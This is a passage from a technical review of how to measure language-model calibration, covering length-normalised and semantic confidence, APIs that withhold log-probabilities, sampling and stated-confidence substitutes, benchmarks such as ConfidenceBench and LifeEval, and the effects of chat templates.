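| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 → 45.7 | 30.2 → 33.5 | 46.6 → 48.9 |
| GPT-J 6B | 38.7 → 39.6 | 28.1 → 23.2 | 33.4 → 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 → 57.6 | 32.0 → 30.8 | 50.2 → 53.1 |

Normalising improved every model on the quizzes. It made little difference to classification with examples, and it lowered F1 for four of the five models on classification without examples.

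Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a second correction, which divides each label's normalised score by its score when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". A label that is easy to continue gets a high score in both cases, so the division removes much of its advantage. For Llama 3.1 8B with five examples, average F1 rose from 54.7 to 63.5, and in the Dickens example the model chose "very positive".

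They also describe the corrected scores as the most reliable, but the ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.135 for length normalisation alone. The method therefore improved the choice of label much more than it reduced calibration error. It also needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't score open-ended answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later applied it to stated confidence, using confidence phrases of different lengths as the labels.

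Kapoor and colleagues tested length normalisation on open-ended answers. They removed the options from MMLU, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B models write their own answers, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade them. They call their score perplexity, but the formula they print has no minus sign, which makes it the geometric mean above. (Perplexity is normally its reciprocal.)

When questions came with answer options, the AUROC of the letter's probability tended to rise with model accuracy. Without options, the length-normalised score generally failed to predict which answers were right, even for the better models. Length-normalised scores may therefore be of little use even for ranking answers to different questions.

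Grading errors may account for some of this, since random ones pull AUROC towards 0.5. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy estimates differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average. Kapoor and colleagues also find no strong relationship between confidence and answer length, but that confidence came from a model they had trained to predict correctness, so the finding is not evidence that sequence probability is independent of length.

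### The probability of a meaning

Instead of correcting the probability of one string, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all strings that give the same answer. The full sum is out of reach, because a model can phrase an answer in countless ways, but sampling gives an estimate:

1. Sample a number of replies at temperature 1.
2. Reduce each reply to its core answer.
3. Group the answers that mean the same.
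4. Take the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence.

This is answer frequency with an explicit rule for what counts as the same answer. In the Paris example, about 90% of samples fall into one group regardless of their length or wording. The share has some sampling error, and estimating it requires many replies per question. Comparing every pair among 50 replies would take 1,225 judgments, although removing exact duplicates first reduces that number.

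The result depends on the grouping rule. If the rule failed to match "It is Paris" with the other two wordings, the result would be 0.65 instead of 0.90. A rule can also merge different answers. One well-designed study told its extraction model to keep only the most precise part of a place name. This turns "Seattle, Washington" into "Seattle", but it would also turn both "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas" into "Paris".

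Kapoor and colleagues compared two ways to calculate a group's share from ten samples. The first counts the replies that agree with the model's main answer. The second adds up those replies' length-normalised scores and divides by the total for all ten. In principle, the second method counts probability twice, because likely replies already appear more often among the samples. With many samples, it would give Paris about 0.98 in the example. In practice, the two methods produced very similar scores. Both could be well calibrated, but they were weak at separating right answers from wrong ones.

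The share also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero it is always 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that fix the temperature by rule of thumb. It also points out that earlier work on meaning-based confidence mostly tested whether that confidence separates right from wrong answers and neglected calibration.

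### Semantic calibration

The most thorough test of that calibration comes from a group at Apple. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define a function $B_x(z)$ that returns the meaning of reply $z$ to question $x$. The probability of meaning $k$ is the sum over all replies that have it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's answer is the meaning with the largest of these probabilities, and that probability is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.70, its answer is right 70% of the time. The definition works for any grouping $B$, so multiple-choice questions are a special case in which $B$ returns an option letter.

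The right-or-wrong verdict here applies to the most common meaning among the model's replies. This is a third target, alongside the correctness of one reply and the success rate over many. If 60% of replies to a question give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, the success rate is 0.60, but the model counts as right.

#### Why a base model might be calibrated

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious why the probabilities of meanings should match real odds. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the real text. Suppose that whenever its semantic confidence is 0.70, the leading meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string with that meaning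 by the same factor $e^{\tau}$ and rescale:

$$p'(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if } z \text{ has the leading meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, the confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.60, while the wordings within each meaning keep their relative probabilities. The average loss falls by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = 0.023$$

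At $\tau = 0$, the slope of the loss equals confidence minus accuracy, here 0.10. If the slope is zero at every level of confidence, the model is semantically calibrated. Because the loss is convex in $\tau$, a zero slope also means that no larger adjustment of this kind would lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss.

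The next step is to assume that pre-training makes every improvement that the model could easily have learned. An earlier theorem supports a related but weaker claim.

That leaves the question of which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model can't change the probability of a whole reply directly, because it writes one token at a time. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the reply will end up with the leading meaning if it continues with token $z_i$. The adjusted probability of that token is then

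$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl(1 - g_i + g_i e^{\tau}\bigr)$$

In the example, if a token guarantees the leading meaning, its probability is multiplied by 0.643. If the token leaves that meaning with a one-half chance, the multiplier is 0.82, and if it rules the meaning out, its probability stays the same. All the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

To make the adjustment, the model must therefore have some internal estimate of what it will answer, even before the first token. It doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could compute the adjustment from these estimates. They don't prove that training would find this addition, and they acknowledge that several steps of the overall argument still lack formal definitions and proofs.

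The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with other objectives, such as reinforcement learning, need not be calibrated. We also shouldn't expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because it usually can't predict its final answer before it starts.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data, so miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, does not contradict it. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute with a single badly calibrated dataset.

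#### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five solved examples, written as short answers, full sentences or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled each model 50 times per question at temperature 1. They used simple rules to extract the final answer from short or reasoned replies to mathematics questions, and a Qwen3 model to extract and group the other answers. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth curve.

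Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in short answers or full sentences. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, whereas in earlier results for option letters, calibration improved with size. The similar results for short answers and sentences are good evidence that grouping removes the effect of wording, which sequence probability can't do.

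Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. These are the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level problems:

| Version and reply style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Chat, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
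| Chat, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Chat, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The chat models' errors for short answers look suspicious. An error of 0.95 in practice requires a model that gives the same answer almost every time and is almost always wrong. Part of the cause may be how answers were extracted. To remove replies that included reasoning despite the instruction, the study dropped those with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. Qwen3 chat models often open with a short marker on its own line to show that reasoning follows, and such a reply could pass the filter. If the extraction rule then took the marker as the answer, all 50 samples would have the same wrong answer. This is only a possible explanation, but these figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much chat training harms calibration.

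The base models also received plain-text prompts, while the chat models received their own template and explicit formatting instructions. Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate these effects. The first was the base model, the second had further training on example conversations, and the third had the same conversation training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. Both tuned models received chat-formatted prompts, so the format can't easily explain the difference between them.

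This result fits the theory, because conversation training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training and DPO doesn't, but it comes from only one family of models. In the first version of the paper's abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement-learning instruction tuning, while in the conference version they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The comparison supports a narrower claim, since one of the two tuned models remained fairly well calibrated.

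With step-by-step reasoning, base models became underconfident on mathematics. Chat models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. These experiments used prompts to get models to reason, so they don't isolate the effect of training a model to reason.

The underconfidence depends partly on the choice of target. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had a weak majority. Suppose that 70% of the replies to every question are right. The most common answer is then always right, so a confidence of 0.70 is too low for a system that takes a majority vote, and its semantic calibration error is 0.30. But 0.70 is also the exact probability that any one reply is right, so it is calibrated for a user who sees a single reply.

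Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. Predictions were worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The result supports the theory, but it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset and doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a general difference between reasoning and direct answers.

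### Which score to use

The choice depends on how many ways the model can express an answer and whether it reasons first:

| Type of question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Lettered options, no reasoning | Letter probability, normalised over the options |
| Fixed list of written labels, no reasoning | Sequence probability of each label, divided by the total for all labels |
| Free answer with essentially one wording, such as a year or a code | Sequence probability |
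| Free answer with several possible wordings | Share of samples with the same meaning |
| Any question answered after reasoning | Share of samples with the same final answer |
| Choice between candidate replies, with no need for a probability | Length-normalised score, tested against correct answers |

Length may still distort the choice among the written labels, so a useful check is whether the model picks short labels more often than they are correct. For free answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of long-form scientific questions, also supports scoring by meaning rather than by token probabilities. None of the scores in the table suits an essay with many separate claims, because the whole text has no single meaning to count.

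The probability of a letter equals the probability of the whole sequence when the reply is just that letter and the model is certain to stop after it. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its meaning when no other wording of that meaning has appreciable probability. Otherwise the sequence probability is lower, because the probability of the meaning is the sum over all its wordings.

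The probability of a letter matches the probability of the meaning only when almost every reply begins with the letter of the option it chooses. In the earlier example where most replies opened with "Sure" or similar, the probability of the meaning was 0.66, which matched neither the raw nor the normalised probability of the letter.

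## Measuring models whose API withholds log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Most commercial models are available only through an API, and the company decides what it returns with the text. Several of the strongest models of late 2026 return no probabilities.

### What the providers return

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and every logprob setting from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which stops the model from reasoning before it replies. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, models that support logprobs return them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the reply.

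User reports suggest that switching reasoning off doesn't always help. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". One user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the generated token, but three returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These informal tests of older models mainly show that support can change without notice.

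Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. According to the Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the interface ignores the logprobs setting and allows exactly one reply per request. Claude 4.7 and newer models also reject any temperature below 1, and the interface lowers anything above 1 to 1. An older version of the documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, listed any temperature from 0 to 1 as allowed. The current English page, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a script that requests logprobs gets a normal reply and no error.

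The evidence for Google and DeepSeek comes from users. According to a forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not yet return logprobs through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't show whether Google's other interfaces return them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to analyse logprobs from DeepSeek but got no usable ones. They got none from OpenAI's o3 either, and o3 accepted only a temperature of 1.

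| Models | Logprobs | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | at most the top 20, and only with reasoning off | adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and newer, OpenAI-compatible interface | none | fixed at 1 |
| Gemini, OpenAI-compatible interface | none, according to a forum reply | not stated |
| DeepSeek | none usable in one 2026 study | not stated |

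For the last two rows, and for other providers such as xAI, the safest check is to send a test request. The evaluator should look for actual numbers in the response, count the alternative tokens at each position, and repeat the test on the day of the experiment.

Switching reasoning off to obtain logprobs also changes what the study measures. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so its logprobs without reasoning describe a mode that many users never use.

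### When the top 20 tokens are enough

A list of 20 tokens is usually enough for a multiple-choice question if the model starts its reply with a letter. The raw confidence is exact whenever the chosen letter is on the list, and the normalised confidence is exact if the list includes every option letter, both with and without a space.

If some letter tokens are missing, the list still limits how much probability they can have, because none of them can be more likely than the last token listed. Let $p$ be the probability of the top letter, $S$ the total for all listed letters, $m$ the number of missing letter tokens and $p_{20}$ the probability of the twentieth token. The normalised confidence then lies between two values:

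$$\frac{p}{S + m\,p_{20}} \;\le\; \text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{p}{S}$$

Suppose A has probability 0.90, B has 0.06, C and D are missing from the top twenty tokens, and the twentieth token has 0.0005. With one token per letter, the confidence in A lies between 0.9365 and 0.9375, so the missing letters make no practical difference.

Now suppose that the model is more likely to open with a sentence than with a letter. A is the only letter on the list, with a probability of 0.004, and the twentieth token has 0.002. Each missing letter could have a probability of up to 0.002, so the confidence in A could be anything from 0.40 to 1. Software that treats missing letters as having zero probability would record 1.00, making the model look certain even though the list contains little evidence of which letter it would choose.

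If the API returns only the probability of the token that the model produced, the evaluator can't normalise it and knows only that the normalised confidence is between the raw probability and 1. That range is narrow for a raw probability of 0.97 but wide for 0.36.

Truncation can also distort the score of a whole reply. If the model samples a token from outside the top 20, OpenAI reports its logprob as −9999. One such token in a 20-token reply lowers the average logprob to about −500, which makes both the sequence probability and the length-normalised score effectively zero. The evaluator should treat −9999 as a missing value or replace it with the logprob of the twentieth token, which is an upper limit on the true value.

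OpenAI's API also returns logprobs only for the tokens in the reply. An evaluator therefore can't submit a list of written labels and get the probability of each one, the method used in the previous section's tests of label length.

When some answer letters are missing, the evaluator must also decide which questions to keep. Michael and colleagues describe normalising over the listed letters when the correct answer is among them. If this means excluding all other questions, it would bias the results by removing cases where the model gave the correct letter almost no probability, which are often its most confident mistakes.

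### What can replace the missing probabilities

Without usable logprobs, there are four common substitutes, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Substitute | How to obtain it | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | Sample many replies and count the answers | The chat model's own distribution over answers |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | A number that the model writes, which need not match its distribution |
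| P(True) | Ask the model whether a given answer is true | The chat model's own distribution over the verdicts "true" and "false" |
| Outside predictor | Train a second model on graded replies | The second model's estimate that the reply is right |

A claim such as "this chat model's probabilities are overconfident" normally refers to the model's distribution over answers. Without log-probabilities, only the frequency of each answer across repeated samples estimates that distribution directly, but other measures can be more useful for deciding which replies to trust.

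### Answer frequency

The procedure needs only text from the API. The evaluator samples $k$ replies and calculates the share that gives each answer, grouping free-text answers by meaning as in the previous section. Each request should start a new conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones, and the evaluator should count refusals and unusable replies separately.

If an answer has a true probability $p$, its share among $k$ samples has a standard error of

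$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and 10 samples, the standard error is 0.145, so a share of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 samples.

A second error arises when the evaluator picks the most common answer and reports its share as the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. Ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise one answer gets a majority by chance. Over all sets of ten samples, the reported share averages 0.62, although each answer has a probability of 0.50.

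| Samples | Standard error at $p = 0.7$ | Average top share when two answers are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.54 |

The bias grows with the number of plausible answers. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an average top share of 0.42 over 10 samples. It is right on 25% of the questions, so its ECE would be 0.17 even though its real probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The bias is small when one answer clearly leads. If two answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the top share averages 0.71.

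Choosing the majority answer and measuring its share in the same samples tends to overstate the model's probability of giving that answer. The evaluator can avoid this bias by taking the first reply as the model's answer and measuring the fraction of the other replies that agree with it. With ten samples from a model that splits evenly between two answers, that fraction averages 0.50. To keep the majority answer, the evaluator can instead choose it from one half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. Both methods leave fewer samples for the estimate, which increases random error.

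Random sampling error also raises the ECE. A calibrated model might give its leading answer a probability of 0.70 on every question and be right on 70% of them. Even if the evaluator always knew which answer was the leading one, that answer's share of 10 samples would vary from question to question. Answers would be right 70% of the time whether their share was 0.50 or 0.90. The ECE would be about 0.11 with 10 samples per question and 0.04 with 100, and adding more questions wouldn't reduce it.

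#### Temperature and cost

How often a model gives an answer depends on the sampling temperature. If the provider lets users set it, temperature 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

When a provider fixes the temperature, evaluators can't choose it. This makes studies of the same model easier to compare, but nobody outside the company can check how much the results depend on the setting. Providers may also restrict sampling in other ways. For example, Anthropic's default top-p is 0.99, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens with a combined probability of 99%, and its newer models reject any other value. This normally has little effect on a leading answer, but very unlikely answers may never appear.

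Sampling is also expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens. If each reply uses 1,000 tokens including reasoning, 20 samples for each of 1,000 questions cost $1,000, or $500 at the batch rate. Asking for a stated confidence takes only one reply per question and costs about $50 at the standard rate.

### Stated confidence

The simplest substitute is to ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested this on chat models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, using three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

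That result helped make stated confidence popular. But token probabilities weren't available for many of the models, so Tian and colleagues sampled 10 answers and used the share of the most common one as its probability. For those models, they were comparing stated confidence with another substitute for token probabilities. With only 10 samples, random error and the inflated top share can add a good deal of ECE, so some of the advantage of stated confidence may come from how they measured the alternative.

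#### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models are prompted to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability that the answer is correct. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times at temperature 1.

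The main score is the Brier score, which has the advantage that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. Guessing at random among four options and always saying 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. But the comparison is hard to interpret when the models are right 55% to 83% of the time. A fairer reference is a forecaster that reports the model's own overall accuracy for every answer. With accuracy $a$, its Brier score would be $a(1-a)$, the fourth column in this selection:

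| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
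| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random baseline but clearly better than the constant forecast, so its stated confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than both. Most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether the answer was right.

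ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. By Brier score this rests on a difference that disappears when rounded to three decimals, while the scores varied by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs. The comparison with the constant forecast gives better support for a difference between the two models. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on it by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Claude's stated confidence told a reader more about which answers to trust.

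Two models also scored better than the human, but the difference was only 0.002, and the human was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

More reasoning may have improved GPT-5's Brier score, which was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting. The gap between low and standard is modest given the variation between runs, and the high setting brought no further gain.

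The wording of the prompt probably influenced the numbers. The prompt defines 25 as guessing randomly among the four options, and many models answered 25% on the unknowable questions, although they were right more often than that. They may have been following that definition rather than estimating their chances. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that stated probabilities can reflect the prompt's framing.

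How refusals are scored matters, as with the unparseable replies in the earlier example. The benchmark replaces an unusable reply with a random letter at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable reply in 18.7% of cases, often because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

#### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running the study, which limits the freedom to pick a convenient method afterwards. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled these to sum to 1. On average, the models had 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

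The average doesn't show that the models were overconfident on the harder questions, which were logic puzzles from the LSAT (the US law school admission test), and mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. To study this effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a task that can vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The model receives a person's sex and the age they have reached, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

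LifeEval compares each stated confidence with the actual probability that a person dies within the stated range, calculated from US life tables. This removes the random error that comes from grading an answer right or wrong based on a single outcome.

When the range was one year either side, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years either side, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can arise just because confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. For example, a model that always gave 60% confidence would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

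The researchers measured the effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence follows difficulty closely, while a slope near 1 means that it hardly responds. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average true probability | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope | Multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 18.0% |
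| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 100% |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 | 61.1% |
| Average of 6 other models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 | 91.4% |

All the models predicted ages about equally well, so the differences in ECE come almost entirely from the stated confidence. Claude Haiku 3's slope of 0.996 means its confidence barely depended on how wide the range was.

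The reasoning models did much better, but they were also newer or larger than several of the others, so the averages don't isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer comparison because they share a base model, and R1, the reasoning model, had a quarter of V3's ECE. Even so, predicting lifespans from two facts is an unusual task, and a model that can recall or work through the life tables has an advantage it wouldn't have on trivia questions.

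The last column shows how coarse stated confidence can be. Several models gave only multiples of 5%, whereas fewer than 1% of the token probabilities in the same study were such values. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds little to the ECE, but it gives many answers the same confidence, so those answers can't be ranked against each other.

Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. The models had reasoned before answering, so the probability of the answer letter mostly reflected a decision already present in their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and it makes the comparison weak evidence about the models' underlying distributions.

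They dropped replies they couldn't parse and 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT questions. If the models failed to give a usable answer more often on the hardest questions, the study may understate their overconfidence on logic problems.

### P(True)

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it judges a proposed answer. They found that the models they tested judged an answer better when also shown several alternative answers the same model had generated.

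The original method needs logprobs, which these APIs withhold. The evaluator can instead ask the model repeatedly whether the answer is true and use the share of "true" replies as the estimate. If 17 of 20 replies are "true", the estimate is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.08. This takes about as much sampling as answer frequency and has the same random error, but it has no upward bias from choosing the most common answer, because the evaluator fixes the answer in advance.

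The result describes the chat model's own distribution, but for the question of whether a given answer is true. A model might give an answer in only 60% of its replies and still judge it true 95% of the time. These numbers measure different things, so a gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. The judgment can also depend on who appears to have written the answer, since models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The next section covers this effect.

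An evaluator can also ask for a percentage instead of a verdict. Michael and colleagues did this with HaluEval, a set of questions with ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false. The models' average confidence in the answers was higher than 52%, the share that were true. This is stated confidence in someone else's answer, and a single reply doesn't show how the model's verdicts would vary.

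### A second model that predicts correctness

The last substitute is to train another model to predict whether a reply is right, instead of measuring the chat model's own confidence. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained such a predictor on 32,419 graded replies to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. The replies came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The predictor is a modified 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes the question, the reply and, where available, the names of the benchmark and the chat model. In a single pass, it outputs the probability that the reply is correct.

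On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862. Hayes and colleagues compared it with other methods on a matched set of 1,953 replies:

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, refitted to graded answers | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and reply length combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
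| Another language model as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio separated right replies from wrong ones much better, but it didn't have the lowest calibration error. Refitting reduced the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.009, but the refitted confidence was still a poor guide to which replies were right.

Part of Pinocchio's AUROC comes from information about which benchmark a question is from. The chat models were right on 17% of the questions in one benchmark and 88% in another, so the benchmark's name alone helps predict whether an answer is right. Without the names of the benchmark and the chat model, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Within single benchmarks, it averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.557 to 0.958.

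The predictor does more than recognise hard questions. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. A predictor that ignored the replies would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question, while Pinocchio averaged 0.726. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed its performance only slightly, so it wasn't relying on hedging alone.

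Methods based on repeated sampling did badly in the same study. One version had an AUROC of 0.467, but it drew its samples from a small Qwen model instead of the chat models under test, so it measured the wrong model's distribution. Hayes and colleagues then sampled Llama 3.1 8B directly and scored its own replies. The sampling methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, but they were still close to chance on the hard benchmarks. More samples didn't help there, so even an accurate estimate of how often a model gives each answer can fail to predict its mistakes.

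Pinocchio has the opposite limitation. Suppose two chat models write the same reply, but one assigns its answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.99. Without the models' names, Pinocchio gives both replies the same score. An ECE calculated from its scores therefore measures Pinocchio's calibration and can't show whether either chat model is calibrated.

The scores also need checking before use on a new model. Across 13 chat models not in the training data, the average AUROC was 0.814, and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.804. But on four open-weight models from that group, the ECE ranged from 0.213 to 0.296. After Hayes and colleagues refitted the scores with 100 graded replies, the ECE fell to between 0.052 and 0.062 with the better of their two methods.

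## How the prompt and chat format change the result

A calibration measurement depends on both the model and the prompt. Adding a chat template, reordering the options or rewording the instruction can change the model's answer to a question, its confidence, or both.

### Separating tuning from the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template by running six pairs of open-weight models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model in plain text, the chat model in the same plain text, and the chat model in its template. Every prompt ended in "Answer:", which in the template stood at the start of the assistant's turn, and the researchers read the letter probabilities at the next token. These are the ECEs:

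| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. The template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1. Most of the extra calibration error therefore appears even without the chat format. But the template accounts for about half of the total ECE increase in the two Llama models, compared with about 1% in Qwen3 4B.

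The template may not account for all of the 2.7 points, because the wording also changed slightly, from "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to "Answer the following multiple-choice question". The experiment also did not test a base model inside a template, so it can't show whether the format affects base models the same way.

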